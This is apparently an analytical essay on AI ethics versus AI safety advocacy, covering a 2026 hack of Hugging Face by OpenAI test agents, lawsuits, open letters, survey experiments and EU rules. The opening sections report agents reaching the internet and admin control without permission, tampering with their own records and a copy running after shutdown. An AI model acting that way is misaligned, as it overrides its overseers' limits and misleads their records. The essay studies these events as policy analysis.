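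The Hugging Face hack is not evidence that AI will cause human extinction. The agents were trying to get a better score on a test, and Greenblatt reports that they rarely seemed motivated to deceive people, although some tampered with their own records. The attackers reached four accounts, and security researchers called the attack noisy and stoppable (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI Hugging Face hack*). They took files and exposed credentials, which is serious for the victim but far below the harm threshold in SB 1047. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, called the attack a crime but asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing power to build cyber defences (Novak, 2026, *Hugging Face Doesn’t Want to Sue OpenAI. It Does Want $100 Million*).

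The argument from this attack to extinction assumes that much more capable agents would pursue larger aims in the same way and that people couldn't stop them. In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators is worried enough about this to call the attack a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get". That is a personal judgment about future systems, which the investigation didn't test.

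The investigation also shows how much outside scrutiny depends on a company's goodwill. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI, which set the dates they could examine and could redact any non-public information. They did not assess how effective OpenAI's safeguards were. Wijk and colleagues accepted free use of OpenAI's models but no payment, and they stand by their conclusions. But they admit that they considered the risk of discouraging companies from inviting investigators again when making some decisions about the text. METR has since called for independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents, including whether particular training runs produced the behaviour. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that these could take weeks or months and would need much deeper access. A company could refuse unless the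 law required it to cooperate.

### Corporate negligence and ordinary law

Many critics think talk of "rogue" agents lets OpenAI off too lightly. *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* (Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) uses OpenAI's own disclosures to reconstruct about nine weeks of missed warnings. On 26 May an OpenAI team saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet without permission, but did not shut them down. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and staff advised that the test could continue. On 5 July another alert showed that agents had gained administrator-level control of an internal system. OpenAI made partial repairs and resumed the tests two days later, shortly before the attack. It didn't shut down the research models until 23 July, and found a last copy still running on 29 July.

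Nguyen and colleagues conclude that these were conventional failures of safeguards and that managers should answer for them. They add that OpenAI fired three researchers who had raised alarms about its internal processes. Reboot Democracy's *The Halitosis of Our Times* similarly blames "a chain of poor human decisions". The AI Now Institute's chief AI scientist, Heidy Khlaaf, separates real safety concerns from unsupported claims about extinction and points to established methods of risk assessment, according to the institute's *Press* page.

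The critics are right about who is to blame, but the agents' behaviour still matters. OpenAI's managers were careless with agents that turned out to be hazardous in a particular way, and a regulator would need to understand both the carelessness and the hazard. Nguyen and colleagues write that there is no evidence that these agents were beyond human control. That is fair, since OpenAI did eventually stop them, but it does not show that people will be able to control the next models.

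California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* dismisses "science fiction fantasies" about rogue AI and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", but it also quotes current and former OpenAI employees on the risk of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control". The state's lawyers thus share the critics' view of what caused the attack and the safety advocates' view of what is at stake.

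The suit relies on two general laws, one against unfair business practices and one against public nuisances. Bonta wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from them (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). If the suit succeeds, it will weaken the safety advocates' claim that existing law doesn't cover these harms. Special laws on catastrophic risk don't guarantee prevention either. The attack happened after SB 53 took effect in California in January 2026.

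Ordinary accountability has been slow, though. Bonta filed the suit four months after the attack, and part of it depends on OpenAI having made misleading promises about safety, so a company that had promised less might be harder to sue. His office also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents over 80 times during testing but refused to give full details. OpenAI says it has published detailed technical and independent reports. A court can still provide a remedy after such a delay when a break-in has harmed a few victims, but it could not do so after a pandemic.

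OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri told Boone that the suit seemed to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. That is a good argument for rules that cover the whole industry, though it doesn't excuse OpenAI. If he is right, a court order against OpenAI alone would leave the same danger at its competitors, which would also avoid the cost of fixing it.

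## The case for joint action against the companies

Some members of both communities think they should campaign together because they want to hold the same few companies to account. California's lawsuit against OpenAI already draws on both outlooks, but one office wrote it, whereas a joint campaign needs two groups to agree on a demand. The groups could try to agree that company power is the underlying problem, or agree only on particular rules while keeping their own reasons for supporting them.

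### A common opponent

*We are fighting a shared battle*, an essay posted on the Effective Altruism Forum soon after GPT-4 came out, traces the harms that concern AI ethics and AI safety advocates to the power of a handful of AI companies, which make decisions for much of humanity without oversight. On this view it hardly matters whether AI is a "stochastic parrot", which strings words together without understanding them, or is close to superintelligence, because the same companies are taking the risks. The essay calls on both communities to slow or stop research on the most advanced systems, reduce hype and press for public scrutiny. As a precedent, it cites solar geoengineering, which smaller coalitions have delayed for at least a decade.

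Some safety researchers share this distrust. In *Reframing AI safety as a neverending institutional challenge*, Casper is suspicious because the goals companies say they must reach to prevent a catastrophe could also bring them trillions of dollars and enough power to rival democratic institutions.

The argument works for research on AGI at a few large laboratories, but it covers only part of what either community worries about. A government chooses to buy the software that wrongly flags someone for benefit fraud, and the vendor may be small. A safety advocate who thinks nobody can control a superintelligent AI would also fear one built by an accountable public laboratory. Most people in both communities also ask for less than an end to the research.

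### Agreeing on a rule but not on the reasons

Earlier writers asked for less than joint action against the companies. Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019), in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, called it a mistake to treat immediate problems such as privacy and bias as unconnected to the risks of superhuman AI. They argued that people worried about the long term should care about today's policies, which could affect what happens much later, and that people working on immediate problems could use the others' forecasts. These are good reasons for the two groups to read each other's work, but they don't settle which law to support. Prunkl and Whittlestone, in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, argued that the near-term and long-term labels describe the real differences badly, since someone can, for example, worry about extreme harm from systems that already exist.

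In *Bridging the Gap*, Stix and Maas (2021) borrowed a more practical idea from constitutional law, the "incompletely theorized agreement", in which people adopt a measure together without agreeing on the reasons for it. The paper cites the Universal Declaration of Human Rights as an example.

The method suits disputes in which nobody expects to resolve the underlying disagreement soon and a practical problem needs attention before then. The dispute over extinction risk plausibly meets the first condition, since neither side knows how to produce a probability that the other would accept. Whether it meets the second is contested, and Stix and Maas admit that they are assuming AI policy is urgent. If both conditions hold, the parties stop arguing about the general question and look for a specific measure that each can support for its own reasons, without changing its views. They write the measure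 precisely enough for a regulator to act on. This kind of agreement doesn't need much dialogue about values, which matters because AlgorithmWatch doubts that real dialogue is possible while one side gives extinction overwhelming weight.

Stix and Maas suggested four subjects for joint action: norms for publishing research that others could misuse, military AI, disinformation, and protection from covert manipulation. One group might care about publishing norms because criminals could exploit vulnerable people, and the other because it worries about the open development of very advanced AI. None of the four subjects covers a general duty on companies that build large models, the issue in the later fights in Europe and California.

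Stix and Maas use historical cases to argue that unity brings influence. In the 1950s and 1960s, natural and social scientists who opposed anti-ballistic missile systems kept to a few concrete goals and helped bring about the 1972 treaty limiting them. Nanotechnology researchers, by contrast, had a public quarrel in 2003 that left their field caricatured. A few chosen cases can't show that unity produces influence, and Stix and Maas say only that division "may have contributed" to nanotechnology's trouble. The missile scientists also had an easier task, because they wanted to stop something rather than design a system of regulation.

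Stix and Maas acknowledge that an agreement like this can collapse suddenly, because nobody has worked out how far it extends. It can also end a conversation that might have led both sides to a better policy. They think the worst outcome is an agreement on words such as "AI developers should ensure responsible AI development", which commit nobody to anything. They would prefer something like a certification scheme with named safety tests.

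### Outside testing before release

A bill could bar developers from releasing a general-purpose model until an independent organisation has tested it and reported the results to a regulator.

An ethics advocate could support independent testing before release because a biased model passes its bias on to every business that builds on it. A tester could submit identical job applications under different names and compare the scores. Without such tests, rejected applicants have to discover the discrimination themselves, while the companies hold most of the evidence. A safety advocate could support testing because nobody can undo a pandemic. They would want to know whether the model helps an amateur make a pathogen, or hides what it is doing from the people supervising it. Both would distrust a company's own assessment of a product it has spent a fortune on.

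Ethics and safety advocates disagree over what the tester should test for. Suppose the tester has three months and 20 staff. Checking for discrimination takes people who know employment law and speak several languages, while checking for help with pathogens takes biologists. Someone has to divide the staff between these tasks and decide what counts as failing. If the model marks down women's job applications but is useless for making weapons, an ethics advocate may want to block its release, while a safety advocate may be content to publish the test result.

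Researchers divide in much the same way. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that both fields worry about inflated benchmarks and unsuitable measurements, but ethics researchers mostly want to measure fairness, while safety researchers want to measure misuse, unreliability and uncontrollable capabilities. They closely read 163 papers that discuss the other field more than in passing, and about three-quarters of those from each field discuss what makes a safety claim credible. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh think a joint account of what tests can establish is the largest opportunity for cooperation.

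The words "before release" also favour the safety advocates. Whether a model discriminates depends partly on how an employer uses it, which a tester can't observe in advance, so ethics advocates would want more tests after deployment. But the wording doesn't fully suit safety advocates either, because a test before release might have been too late to prevent the attack on Hugging Face.

Roytburg and Miller propose benchmarks that would require a model both to treat groups fairly and to resist jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around its safeguards. This would make developers face both problems, but someone would still have to choose the pass marks, and improving one score can lower the other. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh quote research in which methods for reducing toxic speech made models more biased against marginalised groups.

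The bill's supporters could leave the list of tests to the regulator. That would help the bill pass, but the two groups would then argue over the tests before the regulator, where the group with more staff has an advantage. Specifying in the bill who chooses the tests would probably work better. The choice could go, for instance, to a board that includes both civil-rights lawyers and security experts. The groups would then need to agree in advance only on the number of seats, not on the tests.

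### Who decides what safety means

Alondra Nelson, who led work on the White House's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, and the philosopher Seth Lazar raised this problem in the journal Science in July 2023, asking on whose terms people were defining AI safety. In *Advocating for Sociotechnical AI Safety with Alondra Nelson in Science*, Lazar describes the piece as an argument against a narrow technical approach that ignores the social systems around AI. They named human rights, social justice and democracy as values at risk, and wrote that making AI safe "means understanding and mitigating risks to those values, too" (quoted in Albergotti, 2024, *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'*).

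The definition of safety would decide what the tester looks for. Wang (2024) writes in *Contesting AI Safety* that the Blueprint's section on safety covers discrimination and asks for independent audits. A test for bias is therefore a safety test under the Blueprint's definition, but it wouldn't be under SB 1047, which dealt only with catastrophes.

Lazar also helped organise a workshop in November 2023 that brought safety researchers together with researchers on fairness and accountability (Stanford HAI, *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety*, 2024). Stanford's McCoy Family Center for Ethics in Society noted in an account that much work on AI safety leaves out community advocacy groups. Those groups might well have the most to say about which harms testers should look for.

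Some ethics advocates would rather not share the word "safety" with AI safety advocates. *The Siren Song of "AI Safety"* (Chen, 2023) responds to a speech in which Vice President Kamala Harris extended the term to cover threats to individuals and communities as well as to humanity. Chen, policy director of the research institute Data & Society, compares this with the Truman administration's promotion of racial equality as a right to safety from "lawless violence". The political scientist Naomi Murakawa argues that this phrase made lawful violence seem acceptable, and that reformers ended up modernising the police. Chen fears that activists who campaign for "safe AI" will likewise be left asking only for audits and risk management, while a well-funded group sets the terms of debate.

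This is a serious objection to outside testing. Warehouse workers could reasonably object to a system that monitors them even if it was accurate, treated everyone equally and passed every test. The ethics group's name on the bill might also reassure legislators that the bill was about more than extinction, even if the safety group had written all of it. But an organisation that supports one clause can still campaign against workplace surveillance. Chen's argument is stronger against joining a broad campaign under someone else's slogan than against a limited agreement.

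Safety advocates, by contrast, worry that a partner will add other subjects to their bill. Yudkowsky told Albergotti that stopping AI from killing everyone and making bank loans fair are different projects and need different names. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute also wanted more precise language, which would not prevent the two groups from working together. An attendee at a White House advisory committee meeting in March 2024 described a more political danger, that conservatives would come to see AI safety as "woke AI".

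Suppose that in a legislature of 100, 30 members would vote for rules on catastrophic risk and 25 others for rules on discrimination. Neither bill would pass alone, but a combined bill would pass with 55 votes. If five of the 30 voted against the combined bill because they objected to the discrimination rules, it would get 50 votes, one short of a majority.

Nelson answered that many of the broader issues, such as fraud against older people and the surveillance of workers, have some support in both parties. Narrow bills have their own difficulty. Tech Policy Press' *From doomsday to due diligence* warns that talk of catastrophe can sound like science fiction to practical lawmakers. Still, SB 1047 kept to catastrophic risk and easily won votes in the California Senate. The worry about breadth also applies mainly to bills that add one group's demands to the other's. A single testing rule doesn't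 become broader because both groups support it, though it could when someone lists the required tests.

Mistrust between the two communities may be harder to deal with than drafting. Yudkowsky guessed that people working on bias were trying to broaden "safety" to kill efforts against extinction. In *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, Häggström (2024) found that calls for the other community to step back come overwhelmingly from the ethics side, though he places himself mostly on the safety side and relies partly on his own conversations. In *Views on AI Aren't Binary*, Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas suggest that people say so publicly when they agree with the other side, since others may be staying quiet because they think they are alone.

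### How separate the communities are

Joint work would be easier if the two communities already knew each other. Roytburg and Miller mapped who had written papers together in the two fields. They started with 102,329 papers published at twelve conferences from 2020 to 2025, searched them for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, and had a language model remove papers that were mainly about something else. That left 6,442 papers. After excluding anyone with only one paper in the set, their network had 4,564 researchers.

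The number of steps it takes to get from one author to another through shared co-authors is more informative than the 83.1% figure for collaborations within one camp:

| Pair of authors | Linked within 3 steps | Within 5 steps | Within 7 steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two safety researchers | 4.1% | 23.6% | 40.0% |
| Two ethics researchers | 2.3% | 15.0% | 29.5% |
| One of each | 1.8% | 16.9% | 33.8% |

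If the labels were random, 21.5% of the mixed pairs would be linked within five steps, so the gap is real. But an ethics researcher is slightly more likely to be linked within five steps to a given safety researcher than to a given ethics researcher. Ethics research seems to be scattered internally as well as separate from safety research.

Roytburg and Miller also warn that contact between the fields depends on very few people, because the best-connected 5% of authors lie on 88.1% of the shortest routes from one to the other. But this concentration has little to do with safety and ethics, since the figure was still 86.4% when they shuffled the labels at random. They presented the work at the 2026 conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, and they point out that its call for papers tends to put the two subjects in separate tracks.

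By Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's count, 75% of ethics papers and 60% of safety papers never mention the other field. Only 59 papers combined the two fields' concerns, while another 72 mostly discussed both without connecting them. None of the 59 dealt with making models robust against attack, though about a fifth of the papers that ignore the other field did. Existing cooperation is mostly about values and governance, so few people have practice designing the technical tests that a joint testing rule would need.

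But neither study measured campaigning. Lobbyists can agree on a clause without having written a paper together, and SB 1047's sponsors included one group focused on economic power and another focused on catastrophic risk.

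## The open letters of 2023 and the charge of distraction

In late March 2023, two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking companies to stop training anything more powerful. Four AI ethics researchers replied within three days. The two sides wanted several of the same rules, but the researchers thought the institute's reasons for wanting them did more harm than good.

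### The pause letter and the reply

The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called for a public, verifiable pause of at least six months that included every important developer. If the companies didn't agree quickly, governments were to impose a moratorium. During the pause, the companies and outside experts would write common safety rules, with independent auditors checking that systems were "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". The institute explained in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that it did not want to stop other AI research or withdraw products already on sale.

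The signers also wanted new regulators, tracking of large stocks of computing power, watermarks to distinguish synthetic from real media, an auditing system, liability for harm, and public money for safety research. Their reasons ranged from propaganda and the loss of fulfilling jobs to "nonhuman minds" that might replace people. The letter eventually collected 31,810 signatures, but Silicon Valley ignored it, as Semafor's *New petition calls for ban on AI “superintelligence”* (2025) notes.

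The first work cited in the letter's footnotes, as evidence that AI poses profound risks, is the 2021 "Stochastic Parrots" paper on the dangers of large language models. Its listed authors did not welcome the company. Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023), in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, agreed with a number of the recommendations, such as watermarking, which they had proposed themselves. They also agreed that nobody should leave such decisions to "unelected tech leaders", and added that academics who depend on Silicon Valley for money shouldn't make them either. But they thought that "fearmongering and AI hype" about imaginary digital minds overshadowed the good proposals. They wrote that the letter addressed none of three harms already under way:

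- Companies exploit workers and take people's data on a huge scale to make products that profit a few firms.
- Synthetic media are spreading fast, reproducing oppression and damaging the supply of reliable information.
- Power is becoming concentrated in a few hands, which makes social inequality worse.

They were right that the pause letter doesn't mention the people who label data and filter a model's output, or the artists whose work companies use without permission. Their other two complaints are overstated, since the institute raised the problem of propaganda, proposed watermarks, and objected to unelected executives deciding everyone's future.

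Gebru and colleagues wanted a law requiring companies to disclose their training data and model designs, tell people when they are looking at synthetic media, and take responsibility for what their products generate. They also wanted the people most affected, including migrants at automated borders and gig workers, to have a say. The liability and audits proposed in the pause letter would have served some of these aims, though Gebru and colleagues didn't mention that.

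They disagreed more substantially with the pause itself. They objected to treating AI development as a fixed path on which "our only choice is how fast to run". After six months, the same companies could start again with the same data, workers and owners. The institute also wanted researchers to redirect their efforts towards making existing systems more accurate and transparent, so it was asking for more than a slowdown. Still, someone who thinks the problem is who owns and directs AI has little reason to campaign for a delay.

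Mistrust of the institute also contributed to the dispute. Gebru and colleagues called it a longtermist organisation and objected to that philosophy. They pointed out a careless footnote that listed eugenics among technologies with "potentially catastrophic" effects that society had paused. Eugenics did enormous actual harm, and anyone who already suspected longtermists of taking that history lightly would have noticed the word "potentially".

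### One sentence on extinction

The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, published on 30 May 2023, is by contrast a single sentence, calling for "the risk of extinction from AI" to be treated as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The centre said that experts found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that it wanted to show how many shared that concern. Goudarzi (2023) reported in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that more than 350 people had signed by the first day. They included the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, but not Meta's leaders, according to the centre's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023).

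The sentence contained no specific demand. A chief executive could sign the May statement and keep training models, whereas signing the pause letter would have meant calling for their own company to stop work. This probably helps explain why the heads of three leading laboratories signed the centre's statement. The lack of a demand also made it easy for critics to dismiss the statement as publicity, and its wording is close to the empty language that Stix and Maas warned against. However, the centre was trying to start a discussion rather than draft a law.

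Not all the signers agreed with the sentence in the way readers assumed. The security expert Bruce Schneier signed it, but two days after it was published he wrote in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI* that he doesn't think AI threatens humanity with extinction. He had taken the sentence to mean that AI belongs in the same category as pandemics and nuclear weapons, which he thought was "a really low bar". The comparison appealed to him, and he admitted that he should have paid more attention to the word "extinction". The number of signatures is good evidence that many experts took AI's dangers seriously, but weaker evidence that they expected it to kill everyone.

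A few people whose work overlaps with AI ethics also signed the statement. They included Atoosa Kasirzadeh, who later worked with Gyevnár to compare the two fields' papers, and Marian Croak, who ran Google's centre for responsible and human-centred AI. Croak's signature didn't put her at odds with the company, because the head of Google DeepMind signed too.

Most of the criticism was about priorities. Seth Lazar, Jeremy Howard and Arvind Narayanan, in a passage that Schneier quotes with approval, guessed that most signers thought runaway AI would require an unforeseeable scientific advance. If so, they argued, more urgent risks deserved more weight. Other critics pointed to exploited labour, stolen data and natural resource use, according to Popular Science's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same hype*. *Big bang, low bar* quotes an editorial in which the editors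 of Nature told people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today".

Dan Hendrycks, the centre's director, had tried to answer this in advance. His statement in the press release named malicious use and misinformation as immediate risks and said that governments should also address the risk to human existence. Whether governments can do both is partly an empirical question.

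### The Bletchley summit

The British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, held an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Two days before it opened, more than 100 organisations, experts and campaigners sent him an open letter calling the summit a missed opportunity. *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”* (Cantwell-Corn, 2023) lists among the signers Amnesty International, Access Now, Mozilla, the AI Now Institute and several of the largest trade union confederations, including Britain's TUC and the American AFL-CIO.

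The signers objected to the agenda and the guest list. They called the summit "overly focused on speculation about the remote 'existential risks'" of systems built by the companies that wanted to write the rules. Meanwhile, they wrote, algorithms were firing people and lenders were judging applicants by their postcodes. The TUC's Kate Bell complained that unions had no proper representation. The signers added that dealing with present harms would lay the foundations for managing future ones. A safety advocate could accept that point but would find it hard to sign a letter that dismissed their main concern as speculation, just as Gebru found it hard to sign one about digital minds.

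The summit didn't exclude ethics groups entirely. The UK government's official list of attendees, *AI Safety Summit* (2023), includes the AI Now Institute, the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Algorithmic Justice League as well as the Center for AI Safety. AI Now had signed a letter criticising the summit and also attended it, which isn't inconsistent, since the letter was mainly about workers and affected communities.

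Some of those inside issued their own statement, which is in the AI Now Institute's *AI Now Joins Civil Society Groups in Statement Calling for Regulation*. They wanted governments to enforce existing laws and pass new ones requiring independent tests at every stage of development and deployment, with liability and sanctions. They said companies should not "mark their own homework". AI Now, the Algorithmic Justice League, Deborah Raji and Alondra Nelson signed, as did the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank that works on extreme risks.

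Of the 2023 texts, this statement comes closest to a joint demand for outside testing. It stresses present harms as much as the letter to Sunak does, but it calls for laws covering "the full range of risks" and treats action now as preparation for whatever comes later. A group worried about catastrophe could sign it without disowning its own work. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience did, but it was only one group, and the Center for AI Safety did not sign, though it may not have been asked.

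The Future of Life Institute had also changed its approach since March. On 25 October, it and the youth group Encode Justice published a letter on addressing "Both Present Harms and Emerging Threats". The main proposal in its title was licensing, which Raji warned against, so mentioning both kinds of harm would not have won over every ethics advocate.

### The superintelligence statement of 2025

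On 22 October 2025, the Future of Life Institute launched its *Statement on Superintelligence*, which was shorter than its 2023 letter and made a much more drastic demand (Nolan, 2025, *Prince Harry, Richard Branson, Steve Bannon, and ‘AI godfathers’ call on AI labs*). The signers want a ban on developing AI that greatly outperforms people at essentially all mental tasks. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and the public strongly supported it. The institute has since counted 134,015 signatures.

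The institute chose its wording more carefully this time. A short introduction mentions people losing their economic usefulness, power, freedom and civil liberties, and lists extinction last. The condition about public support also gives people who care more about democracy than about rogue machines a reason to sign. The institute's announcement, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), collects the signers' reasons, which vary a good deal. The computer scientist Stuart Russell cites the chance of extinction. Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, talks about human rights and inequality. The actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt complains about companies that would "groom our kids" and make a fortune from advertisements. The signers also include Steve Bannon and Susan Rice, who was Barack Obama's national security adviser.

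This is the sort of agreement Stix and Maas recommended, and it crossed party lines more successfully than anything in 2023. The ethics community is much harder to find among the signers. Hardin names about 25 from outside the institute, and none of them wrote the "Stochastic Parrots" reply or represents DAIR, AI Now or AlgorithmWatch. With so many signatures, some AI ethics researchers have surely signed, but the institute would have had every reason to advertise Timnit Gebru's name next to Bannon's. No head of a leading AI company appears either, which is less surprising now that signing meant asking for a ban on the company's stated goal.

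The word "superintelligence" may have put ethics advocates off, as "digital minds" had in 2023. Someone who thinks companies exaggerate what their products can do may not want to sign a petition against the most exaggerated version. Emily Bender still held this view of the companies in May 2026, when she described their warnings as part of a "pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power", according to the Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026). That month, in *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole*, Bender and Hanna (2026) criticised Senator Bernie Sanders for hosting a panel on AI's existential threat with Max Tegmark, the institute's co-founder.

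A broader set of demands won more support from some of the institute's former critics. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) repeats the call to prohibit superintelligence, but as one of more than 30 principles, which include preventing AI monopolies, making developers liable for defects, protecting children and giving people control over their data. The AFL-CIO's Tech Institute, the American Federation of Teachers, Public Citizen and TechEquity endorsed it alongside the Future of Life Institute and PauseAI. Meredith Whittaker, the president of the Signal Foundation and a co-founder of AI Now, also endorsed it. In June 2023, she had called talk of extinction a "ghost story" that was hijacking attention from regulation.

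The AFL-CIO had signed the letter to Sunak about "remote" existential risks, but by endorsing the declaration it now supports a ban that many safety advocates want. It may have come to take those risks more seriously as AI improved, or it may have accepted a clause it cared little about for the sake of the rest. AI Now and DAIR have not endorsed the declaration. Adding demands about corporate power seems to have won over unions and consumer groups more easily than the organisations at the centre of AI ethics.

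### Testing the charge on the public

Gebru and colleagues called it dangerous to "distract ourselves" with visions of utopia or apocalypse. For two years, both sides mostly asserted or denied that warnings about extinction make people care less about present harms. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) then tested the claim in three online survey experiments with 10,800 participants, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*.

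The first experiment, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans. In each, one group read five news headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a threat to human existence. A second group read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times to keep the style consistent across groups.

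Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely the harms were within ten years, and how large the impact would be. If extinction warnings distract people, those who read them should give immediate harms lower ratings than the control group did. These are the main differences:

| What participants rated | Experiment | Scale | Difference from control group | Adjusted P value |
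| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | 0.00 |
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | 0.00 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
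| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A P value is the chance of getting a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect, and researchers usually want it below 0.05. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted theirs upwards because testing many hypotheses makes a few flukes likely.

Reading headlines about extinction made people think AI was more capable of causing it. They did not generally take the immediate harms less seriously, and in the first experiment they thought AI was more capable of causing those too. Participants also considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

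The exception is the second experiment, where people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower. The adjusted P value is just above the usual cut-off for significance. In the larger third experiment, the difference was slightly positive, and its unadjusted P value of 0.45 implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.2 to +0.4. A drop as big as the earlier one therefore looks unlikely, at least among Americans answering the third survey. But half the participants in the second experiment were British, and each participant rated one harm of each kind instead of the whole list, so the effect may have been real and depended on one of these differences. The paper's title makes a stronger claim than its text, in which Hoes and Gilardi say only that they found no "consistent evidence" of distraction.

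The experiments also tested a mild version of the charge. Participants read five headlines in one sitting, whereas the critics worried about months of news coverage and speeches by prime ministers. The main questions let participants rate everything highly, so nobody had to choose between funding research on bias and research on runaway AI.

Even so, the experiments were large, their design was announced in advance, and they are much better evidence about public opinion than either side had in 2023. They make it hard to argue that people who hear about extinction stop caring about discrimination or lost jobs. Some safety advocates draw a broader conclusion. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* treats the study as proof that the whole charge of distraction "simply is not true". Hoes was more careful in the University of Zurich's announcement, saying that discussion of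 long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones. The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise treats the result as evidence against distraction in individuals, and leaves open the effect on funding, institutional agendas and regulators' attention.

### Media space and lawmakers' time

People can start worrying about extinction from AI without worrying any less about losing their jobs, and reading that AI is powerful may well make them worry more about both. But front-page space is limited, and so is the number of hearings a legislative committee can hold before the session ends.

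Distraction is hard to define because the amount of media coverage isn't entirely fixed. Suppose a newspaper runs ten stories a month about AI, two about extinction and the rest about present harms. After the open letters it runs 20, eight of them about extinction. The share about present harms has fallen from 80% to 60%, but the number has risen from eight to 12. A critic could truthfully say that extinction was crowding out other subjects, and a safety advocate that it had brought them more readers. Hoes and Gilardi cite a study of British headlines to support their remark that alarmist coverage often matches existential-risk themes. That is evidence of what newspapers printed, but not of what they would have printed otherwise.

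The same difficulty affects claims about cause. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) analyzes the argument that talk of extinction distracts by creating hype and investment. A simpler explanation is that ChatGPT caused both the investment and the fear. If so, investment and extinction warnings would have risen together in 2023 even if the warnings had no effect. The argument also needs another step, because more investment in AI doesn't obviously make anyone less interested in its harms.

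The survey experiments did not measure lawmakers' time, which matters most for legislation, and there are reasonable arguments on both sides. A committee that spends its only hearing of the month on pathogens can't spend it on automated hiring, and Venkatasubramanian doubted that Congress would act on AI twice. But staff whom legislators hire to understand one kind of AI risk can work on others, and a frightening subject may get AI onto the agenda.

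The Bletchley summit is the critics' best example of distraction. Three of its four discussions of risk dealt with misuse, unpredictable advances and loss of control, leaving one for effects on society such as bias and threats to democracy. The critics were right about the agenda, but it is less clear that the summit took time away from anything. If Sunak hadn't been worried about catastrophe, he might not have held an international meeting about automated hiring instead. The attendees' statement suggests that ethics groups got some use out of the summit, though they would probably have preferred one on the subjects they had spent a decade studying.

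President Biden's executive order on AI is evidence against the charge of distraction. He signed it on 30 October 2023, the day the letter to Sunak came out and five months after the extinction statement. Besides safety tests for the most powerful models, it covered discrimination, privacy and workers' rights, which should have been thinly covered or missing if extinction warnings had taken over the White House's attention. But a president can put as many subjects as he likes into one order, without having to win a floor vote before a session ends. A legislature is a harder test, especially one considering separate bills on catastrophic risk and discrimination at the same time, as California's was in 2024.

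## The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models

In Europe, AI ethics and AI safety groups were already signing the same documents before ChatGPT came out. They agreed that a company that builds a general-purpose model should be responsible for it, even when someone else uses it. They agreed less on which harms the company should have to look for, which became the main dispute once work on the detailed rules began in 2024.

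### The gap in the 2021 proposal

The European Commission's 2021 proposal regulated uses of AI, so it placed almost no duties on the developer of a model with no particular use. If a start-up adapted a large company's language model to rank job applicants, the start-up would have to document this high-risk system, check the data for bias and test the results. But it would not have seen the data the model learned from and could not change it. The large company, which chose that data, would have no such duties.

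Kak, Myers West, Hanna and colleagues (2023), in *Five considerations to guide the regulation of "General Purpose AI"*, point to Article 28 of the proposal, which implied that the original developer would become responsible only if it significantly adapted its own model for a high-risk use. The Council tried to fix this in December 2022 by giving original developers some duties, but left the Commission to decide what they were. It also added Article 4c, which released a developer from these duties if its instructions ruled out all high-risk uses and it had no good reason to expect misuse. A developer could therefore have used one sentence in a manual to shift the burden back to the start-up using its model.

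### A joint letter before ChatGPT

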